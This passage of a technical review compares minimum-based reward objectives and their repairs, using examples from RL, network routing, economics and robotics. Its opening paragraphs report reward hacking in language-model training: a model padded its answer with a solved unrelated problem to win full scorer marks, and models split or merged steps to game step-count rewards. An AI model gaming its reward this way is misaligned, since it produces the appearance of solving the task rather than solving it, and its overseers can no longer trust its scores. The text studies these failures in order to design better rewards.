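Cheng and colleagues suggested that generative scorers, which write their judgments as text, might detect empty answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with such scorers, though they did not use the lowest step score as the reward. Without strict format rules, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the scorer gave full marks for that problem.

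Rewards based on counting steps caused more trouble. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the model split easy operations into many small steps. If four of five steps are correct, the share is 80%, and splitting those four into nine raises it to 90%. When another version divided the step rewards by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step.

Scoring the finished solution gave a better reward. With this reward and format rules, the model averaged 47.4 on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 when trained on checked answers. This fits Cheng and colleagues' diagnosis, because a scorer given the finished solution can detect whether anything is missing.

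Models also merge steps when the reward penalizes them for writing too many. In *Beyond Token Length* (2025), the reward favoured correct answers with fewer steps. The model first shortened its answers as intended, then began combining several steps into one paragraph. The researchers dealt with this by ending training once the answers stopped getting shorter.

Thinking without solving has also appeared in video-editing agents. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent trained with a fixed weight on its process rewards. Late in training, it kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem.

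*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, repeats Cheng and colleagues' main argument that using the minimum stops models from producing thinking steps without solving the problem. The experiments support that claim, but the same models later failed in a different way and stopped solving problems. *PRPO* (2026) accepts that the minimum can prevent collapse but objects that it discards much of the information in the step scores, especially the higher ones. Maximizing the minimum also ignored everything above it in networks and robots.

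### Do short solutions win when the lowest step decides?

Ranking solutions by their lowest step score does not change the model that wrote them, so the model cannot learn to write less. But the ranking could still favour short solutions. Suppose two solutions are equally sound, one with five steps and one with twenty, and all the step scores are drawn independently from the same distribution. The lowest of the 25 scores will be in the longer solution 80% of the time, so the shorter one will usually rank higher. Real step scores are probably not independent, since some problems and writing styles score well throughout, which would weaken the effect.

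Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions more strongly than taking the minimum does. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced PRM800K, compared the two methods and found that the product was slightly biased against solutions with more steps, but also slightly more accurate. *ToolComp* (2025) also found that the product favoured shorter attempts in tasks where a model uses several software tools.

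*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) uses algebra to explain the difference between multiplying step scores and taking their minimum. If the steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the product is 0.45 and the minimum is 0.7. Removing the first step raises the product to 0.50 and leaves the minimum unchanged. Removing any step that scores below 1 raises the product, but the minimum rises only if that step was the single lowest.

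This assumes that the other scores stay the same, but a scorer may rate the remaining steps differently once one is missing. Zheng therefore had seven scorers rate shortened solutions afresh on two benchmarks. In each group of 32 solutions, Zheng replaced one solution with a copy of another that had a step removed. On average, this changed the winner about 10 percentage points more often under the product than under the minimum. The minimum was less sensitive to missing steps than the product, but the test does not measure how often the minimum ranks a short solution above an equally good long one.

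Whether the minimum ranks solutions well depends on what the scores mean. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores for whether a step is correct from estimates of whether the solution will succeed. The minimum suits scores for correctness, but the last score is more informative for estimates of success, which can start low and rise later. This may explain why *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), whose scorer was trained to estimate success, found that the last score beat both the minimum and the product.

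Even where the minimum makes sense, it is not always the most accurate choice. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the average ranked solutions slightly better, but kept the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. In *ToolComp*, the highest step score worked best by far, partly because it tended to favour later steps, which were a better sign of success. An agent that uses tools can retry a failed call, so its worst step need not ruin the result.

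## Changes to the objective and what each one fixes

If an agent can recover from a bad step, as a model that retries a failed tool call can, its objective should give it some credit for the recovery. Several changes to the minimum objective do this without going all the way back to a plain sum. The four reward streams from the first section are a quick test of each:

- A: 5, 5, 5, 5
- B: 4, 9, 9, 9
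- C: 5, then the episode ends
- D: 5, 9, 9, 9

The minimum ties A, C and D and puts B last. A better objective would put D first and C last, and would put B above A wherever a loss of one point does no lasting harm. The sum ranks them this way, but it also lets enough later nines make up for a disastrous first step. The aim is to get this ranking while keeping some protection against disasters.

### Comparing the second-worst reward, then the third

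Leximin sorts each stream from its lowest reward to its highest and compares the sorted lists entry by entry. D and A tie at 5, and then D's 9 beats A's 5, so D ranks higher. B still ranks below A, however high its other rewards are, because its lowest reward is 4 and A's is 5.

When the lowest rewards are tied, leximin also gives the second-lowest reward absolute priority over all higher ones. It prefers 5, 6, 6, 6 to 5, 5.9, 1,000, 1,000 because the second-lowest reward is 0.1 higher.

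Stream C has only one reward, so leximin needs a rule for the three missing steps. The choice of rule decides whether stopping pays.

| Value of a missing step | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Infinite | C, D, A, B |
| 7 | D, C, A, B |
| 4.5 | D, A, C, B |
| 0 | D, A, B, C |

Setting the value to infinity follows the convention for the end of an episode in the minimum Bellman equation. That convention lets stopping tie with continuing under the plain minimum, but it makes stopping strictly better under leximin. A value of 0 rules out stopping here only because the rewards are positive. If every step earned −1, a value of 0 would make stopping attractive again. A sensible value is whatever an idle step is worth to the designer.

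In a network, where only complete routes count, the infinite value does little harm. In the earlier example, leximin picks S–A–D–T, with sorted widths of 5, 8 and 9, and rejects every detour. Leximin can still favour very long routes. A route with one link of width 5 and a hundred of width 9 would beat S–A–D–T because its second-narrowest link is wider.

In tasks without chance, an agent can learn leximin, which compares the worst rewards first and breaks ties with the next worst, step by step. This works because inserting the same reward into two sorted lists never changes which list is better. For the same reason, a past loss no longer makes the agent indifferent to later rewards, so after a reward of 2 it still prefers 9, 9, 9 to 3, 3, 3. The drawback is that the value of a state becomes a list with one entry for each remaining step of the episode.

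Randomness is a bigger obstacle to using leximin. When rewards can take any value in a range, no single number can represent a leximin ranking, so the agent has no expected score to maximize. A designer would have to choose an additional rule for handling uncertainty, such as applying leximin to the expected reward at each step.

### The shortest of the widest paths

A simpler fix keeps the minimum and breaks ties with a second number, such as total reward. Using total reward gives the ranking D, A, C, B. D now beats A, and C no longer ties with either. But stopping still ranks higher whenever continuing would bring a reward even slightly below the lowest so far. For example, a single reward of 5 ranks above the sequence 5, 4.99, 9, 9.

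When several paths tie for widest, network engineers often choose the shortest. This rule would rank C first among the four streams, so it suits only tasks in which the agent has to reach a destination.

Combining two criteria can also defeat methods that work one step at a time. APNIC's *Routing on multiple optimality criteria* (2020) illustrates this with a network of four points, u, v, w and x, where data has to travel from u to x. Suppose the links have these widths:

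| Link | Width |
|---|---|
| u–v | 5 |
| v–x | 5 |
| v–w | 10 |
| w–x | 10 |

From v to x, the route through w has width 10 and the direct link has width 5, so v keeps the route through w and discards the direct link. From u, the first link limits both routes to width 5, so the shortest of the widest paths is u–v–x, which has two links. But u can only extend the route that v kept, so its data takes u–v–w–x, which has three links.

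The preference between the two routes flips when both gain the same first link. A criterion that never allows such a flip is called isotonic. According to APNIC, a standard protocol, in which each point passes its best route to its neighbours, finds optimal routes if and only if the criterion is isotonic. Width alone and length alone are both isotonic, but width with ties broken by length is not. A learning agent that stores one best continuation for each state has the same weakness as the protocol.

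One remedy is to discard fewer partial paths. The algorithm in *Short and Wide Network Paths* (2019) labels each partial path with its number of links and its width, and drops a label only if another at the same point has no more links and is at least as wide. Point v would then keep both of its routes. The extra memory is limited because each point needs at most one label per distinct width.

An agent can also include the running minimum in its state. If it has already crossed a link of width 5 when it arrives at v, a wider route can't raise its minimum, so it takes the direct link. If it starts at v, it goes through w. A router that chooses the next hop from the destination alone has to make the same choice in both cases.

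None of these methods helps when two minimums differ only slightly. Treating small differences as ties would address this, but it can make preferences circular. Suppose differences of up to 0.1 count as ties, and the higher total breaks a tie. One plan has a minimum of 5 and a total of 10, a second has 4.92 and 20, and a third has 4.84 and 30. The second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because its minimum is 0.16 higher.

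### Adding the total to the minimum

A weighted mix gives the total some influence even when the minimums differ. If the sum has weight w, the score is

w × sum + (1 − w) × minimum.

| Weight on the sum | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 5.75 | 5.35 | 5 | 6.35 |
| 1/12 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 5 | 7.25 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 9.4 | 5 | 10.4 |

With any positive weight, D ranks first and C ranks below A. B overtakes A once the weight exceeds 1/12, but some protection against low rewards remains. At a weight of 0.2, for example, the agent would accept a first reward as low as 2.6 in exchange for the three nines.

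Even a tiny weight on the total reward can correct the excessive caution described earlier. In the 100-step example, the dull policy's expected minimum was 0.11 higher than the varied policy's, but its total was 240 lower, so a weight of about 0.0005 on the total is enough to make the agent choose the varied policy.

The weight is hard to choose because its effect depends on the episode's length. If A and B continued in the same way for 100 steps, B would overtake A at a weight of 1/396 instead of 1/12. The threshold varies less when the minimum is mixed with the average reward. It is about 0.27 for four steps and 0.20 for 100. But using the average makes A and C tie again.

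When rewards are negative, an agent that maximizes their sum has a reason to quit early. Mixing the sum into the objective can also bring back this incentive, but in this case a survival bonus removes it.

Economists have studied this kind of mix in models of saving. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Long call theirs the mixed Bentham-Rawls criterion, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham and Rawls. It scores a plan by

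(1 − θ) × discounted sum of utilities + θ × lowest utility,

where θ is a weight between 0 and 1. Their argument for it treats each party in Rawls's original position as a family line. A family is in some ways like one long-lived person, who may reasonably trade the present against the future. It is also many people, and the least fortunate of them have a special claim.

They simulated an economy that starts with half the capital it would eventually hold under the discounted sum. Utility was the logarithm of consumption, and θ was 0.5. The table gives the first generation's consumption as a share of the level the discounted-sum plan eventually reaches.

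| Criterion | First generation consumes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | 71% | Consumption rises at once |
| Mixed | 83% | Flat for about five generations, then rises |
| Maximin | 89% | Consumption never rises |

The first three generations averaged about 22% more welfare under the mix than under the discounted sum. The economy still escaped poverty, and after about eight generations welfare rose above the level where maximin would have kept it forever.

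The minimum term protects whichever generation is worst off, which isn't always the first. In another simulation, a society started with four times as much of a natural resource as the discounted-sum plan would eventually leave. Early generations ran the stock down under both the discounted-sum plan and the mixed plan, but under the mixed plan depletion stopped after about 120 generations, with 80% more left than the discounted-sum plan would eventually leave.

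*The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle* (Figuieres, Long and Tidball, 2016) proves a more general result for economies that build up their stock. Under fairly standard assumptions, the gap between the richest and poorest generations is no larger with the mix than with the discounted sum. In the paper's worked example, a larger θ makes the poorest generations better off and lengthens the flat period.

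Ha-Huy and Nguyen show that the mix is equivalent to maximizing the discounted sum above a floor. The weights determine how far the floor lies below the maximin level. If the economy is productive enough to outweigh the discount, any positive weight on the sum leads to some early sacrifice. With the four streams, the weight must be above 1/12 for this to happen, because the agent has to give up a whole point or nothing and has only three later steps to benefit.

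Suppose the linear economy from earlier starts with 100 units of capital, utility is logarithmic, the discount factor is 0.9, and the planner gives equal weight to the discounted average utility and the lowest utility. Under the best plan, the first four generations consume about 35.8 units each, the fifth consumes 52.5, and consumption then grows by 80% per generation. Maximin would give every generation 50 units, while maximizing the discounted average alone would give the first generation 10.

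According to both papers, such plans are generally time-inconsistent. In this example, the second generation inherits about 128 units. A planner who started afresh would let it consume 46 units instead of the planned 35.8, because the first generation's low consumption would no longer count toward the minimum. An agent that keeps its running minimum in its state avoids this problem because its past low still counts.

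### The lander that kept its top speed down

The running-minimum conversion also makes it easy to train an agent on a mix of the ordinary and worst-reward objectives. The agent receives a weighted sum of its ordinary reward and its converted reward, which any standard algorithm can maximize.

Nägele and colleagues, for example, trained a lander on a mix of a sum and a minimum. They penalized its top speed with a weight c, which is equivalent to rewarding the minimum of its negative speed. As described earlier, this lander traded speed against landing reward better than an agent penalized for its squared speed at every step.

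A summed penalty like that can be lower for a flight with a higher peak speed. Suppose one lander covers 12 metres in four steps at a speed of 3, and another covers the same distance with one step at 5 and seven at 1. The squared speeds add up to 36 for the first flight and 32 for the second, so the second gets the lower penalty even though it reaches a speed of 5.

Nägele and colleagues trained five agents of each type for each of several values of c and plotted the landing reward against the largest increase in speed during the flight. They suggest the same approach for limiting the peak forces on a robot's joints.

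The result is good evidence that an agent can learn a mixed objective in a random environment. It is weaker evidence that the mix is better in general, because the plot measured peak speed, which only one type of agent had in its objective, and because only one of the two penalties squared the speed.

### A floor under the total

Maximizing a mix of the worst reward and the total amounts to maximizing the total with a floor on the worst reward, so a designer can also set that floor directly.

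| Floor | Streams that qualify, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | D, B, A, C |
| 5 | D, A, C |
| 6 | None |

With a floor of 4, the ranking is exactly the one a better objective should give. The agent accepts B's early loss, values D's rewards of 9 and has a reason not to stop after one step. With a floor of 5, it rejects B. Stopping can still be the better choice if every way of continuing would lead to a reward below the floor.

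Some tasks have a natural floor, such as a clearance of zero metres from an obstacle. For other tasks, the designer can find the highest achievable minimum and decide how far below it to set the floor. If the floor is set exactly at that minimum, the method is the same as breaking ties by total reward, and the agent will again refuse every temporary loss that lowers the minimum.

A floor is also a sharp cutoff. If the floor is 4, a reward of 3.99 disqualifies a stream no matter what follows, while streams with minimums of 4 and 5 are equally acceptable. A floor is therefore better suited to preventing collisions than to avoiding slightly disappointing rewards.

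When no policy can meet the floor, the designer needs a fallback, such as lowering the floor or maximizing the lowest future margin until the agent is safe again. This situation is common when rewards are random. In the 100-step example, the varied policy has about a 13% chance of falling below 2 at some point and about a 0.003% chance of falling below 0. Its rewards have no lower limit, so it can't guarantee any floor, and the designer has to choose an acceptable risk as well as a floor.

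*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy to maximize total reward while staying safe. The method learns two values for each action. The safety value estimates the lowest future safety margin under the current policy, using a version of the discounted safety equation. The joint value is roughly the lower of the expected total reward and the safety value, so a dangerous action gets a low joint value even if its expected reward is large.

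The cap could also interfere with safe actions, because a task may be worth thousands of points while the margin is half a metre. Rao and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the safety margin by a large number K. Their proof that the method reaches the best safe performance requires K to be at least

(2 − γ)R / [(1 − γ)δ],

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and δ is the lowest safety value that a safe policy could have anywhere in the safe region. If R is 1, δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, K has to be at least 1,010.

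They tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated robot tasks, with an adversary that pushed the robots toward failure. Each average covers five training runs with 300 test episodes each. The table gives the average reward for four of the tasks, with the average cost of safety violations in brackets. The last column shows results for a version of PPO that limits the average total cost instead of keeping every step safe.

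| Task | Joint method | Safety filter | PPO with an average-cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Walker2d | 2,870 (0) | 973 (0) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 1,783 (0) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0) | 1,000 (0) | 506 (0.60) |

Of the five methods, the joint method had the highest average reward on 6 of the 11 tasks, and it beat the safety filter on 10. Its average cost never exceeded 0.03. On four of the other five tasks, the methods that earned more reward also had more violations. The cost of 152.87 probably comes from one bad training run out of five, since the standard deviation was 341.

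When Tang and colleagues trained the Hopper robot to maximize its lowest reward, it stopped using its joints and fell. Here its objective combined total reward with a limit it had to stay within, and it almost never failed. The two experiments used different algorithms, so they are not a controlled comparison, but the difference fits the explanation for why the earlier robot stopped using its joints.

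The strict guarantee covers only states from which some policy can stay safe, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break it. A very large K can make training unstable, so engineers have to tune K. The method also needs a well-defined safety margin and full knowledge of the state, which a robot outside a simulator may not have.

### Softening the minimum

The repairs so far keep an exact minimum somewhere in the objective. A soft minimum replaces it with a smooth formula in which every reward has some influence:

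−log[exp(−r1) + exp(−r2) + ... + exp(−rT)].

The lowest reward contributes the largest term, so it has the most influence. Engineers like this formula because it lets an optimizer improve every step of a plan at once, instead of only the worst one.

The soft minimum ranks D above A, and even B above A, because A repeats its lowest reward four times. But C now scores highest.

| Score | A | B | C | D |
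|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Soft minimum | 3.61 | 3.98 | 5 | 4.95 |
| Soft minimum with division by steps | 5 | 5.37 | 5 | 6.33 |

Every extra step adds a positive number inside the logarithm, which lowers the score. Even a reward of 9 after a reward of 5 lowers it slightly. Stopping early only tied for best under the exact minimum, so softening the minimum for convenience can make the problem of early stopping worse.

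Dividing the sum inside the logarithm by the number of steps removes this penalty. D then ranks first and B second, while A and C tie at 5. The objective no longer favours stopping, but it still gives the agent no reason to prefer four rewards of 5 to a single 5.

The division also keeps the agent from becoming more cautious as episodes get longer. The varied policy's expected score is about 4.5 over both 100 and 1,000 steps, compared with 2.6 for the dull policy, so the agent chooses the varied policy at either length.

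The agent still limits how deep a dip it will accept. With four steps, it rejects any plan with a reward more than log 4, or about 1.39, below a steady alternative, however high the other three rewards are. B's dip is 1, so the agent accepts it. A first reward of 3 followed by three rewards of a million would score 4.39 and lose to A.

If we multiply the rewards by a sharpness β before applying the formula, then divide the result by β, this limit becomes (log 4)/β. A higher β makes the agent stricter. At a very high β, the undivided formula ranks streams as leximin does when missing steps count as infinitely good, which also shows why it favours stopping.

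In safety tasks, dividing by the number of steps can give an unsafe run a positive score. Suppose a drone has a margin of 5 metres for 99 steps and −0.5 metres for one, when it hits an obstacle. The soft minimum is about 3.8 with the division and about −0.8 without it. The score should be negative because the drone hit something, so the undivided version is the correct one here.

The undivided soft minimum is never above the true one, so a positive score guarantees that every margin is positive. But requirements in signal temporal logic often combine minimums with maximums, and a soft maximum can overestimate the true one. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that a positive smoothed score therefore guarantees success only if it exceeds the possible error. The error can be small, as in one of their plans with β set to 10, where the smoothed score was 0.731 and the true score was 0.778.

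### Averages that keep the right sign

Their own averaged score avoids this problem by treating success and failure separately. For a requirement that must hold at every step, the score first scales the margins to between −1 and 1. If all the margins are positive, it adds 1 to each, takes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers) and subtracts 1. If any margin is zero or negative, it averages all the margins, counting the positive ones as 0. The result is positive only when every margin is positive.

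Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and the agent has to stay above a limit. The four streams then score as follows.

| Limit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 4.5 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

With a limit of 0, B passes despite its early loss, and D gets credit for its nines. With a limit of 4.5, B fails. The limit works like a floor, but above it the score uses an average instead of a total, so A and C tie again. That tie matters less in signal temporal logic, where the requirement usually fixes the time period in advance.

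Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, extend the score to continuous time, partly because a robot can pass through an obstacle between two time steps that both look safe. They say they chose the geometric mean for requirements of this kind because it is sensitive to unevenness, so one moment close to failure lowers the score.

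The effect is fairly weak, however. Margins of 0.01, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99 score 0.68, while four margins of 0.5 score 0.50. An agent that maximizes this score would rather come very close to failure once than keep a moderate margin throughout. If the margins are uncertain, the designer needs a stricter limit.

In the noise test described earlier, which used 100 simulations with different amounts of noise, plans based on the averaged score failed less often than plans based on the smoothed score. Before noise was added, the smoothed-score plan touched the centre of each of the two target regions once. The averaged-score plan spent two steps in the first region and three in the second, so it had more chances to succeed when noise pushed the robot off course.

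That improvement came from the requirement to visit each region "eventually", for which the standard score is the value at the best moment. No requirement in the task had to hold at every step. The test therefore supports averaging over time in general, but does not measure the effect of replacing the worst moment's value with an average.

The table sets the repairs against the four main faults. The entries assume positive rewards.

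| Repair | Stopping early | Refusing a temporary loss | Caution that grows with length | Ignoring higher rewards | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin, missing steps infinite | Worse | Remains | Remains | Fixed | Each state needs a list of values |
| Leximin, missing steps zero | Fixed | Remains | Remains | Fixed | Each state needs a list of values |
| Ties broken by total | Fixed only for ties | Remains | Remains | Fixed only for ties | Step-by-step methods can fail |
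| Sum mixed with minimum | Fixed if the sum has enough weight | Fixed if the sum has enough weight | Fixed if the sum has enough weight | Fixed | The right weight depends on length |
| Sum above a floor | Fixed unless continuing breaks the floor | Fixed above the floor | Depends on the floor and accepted risk | Fixed | The floor may be impossible to meet |
| Soft minimum | Worse | Fixed for small losses | Reduced | Fixed for equal lengths | Extra steps always lower the score |
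| Soft minimum with division by steps | Can still tie | Fixed for small losses | Fixed for ordinary variation | Fixed | A failure can get a positive score |
| Averaged robustness | Can still tie | Fixed above the limit | Depends on the limit | Fixed above the limit | A near miss costs little |
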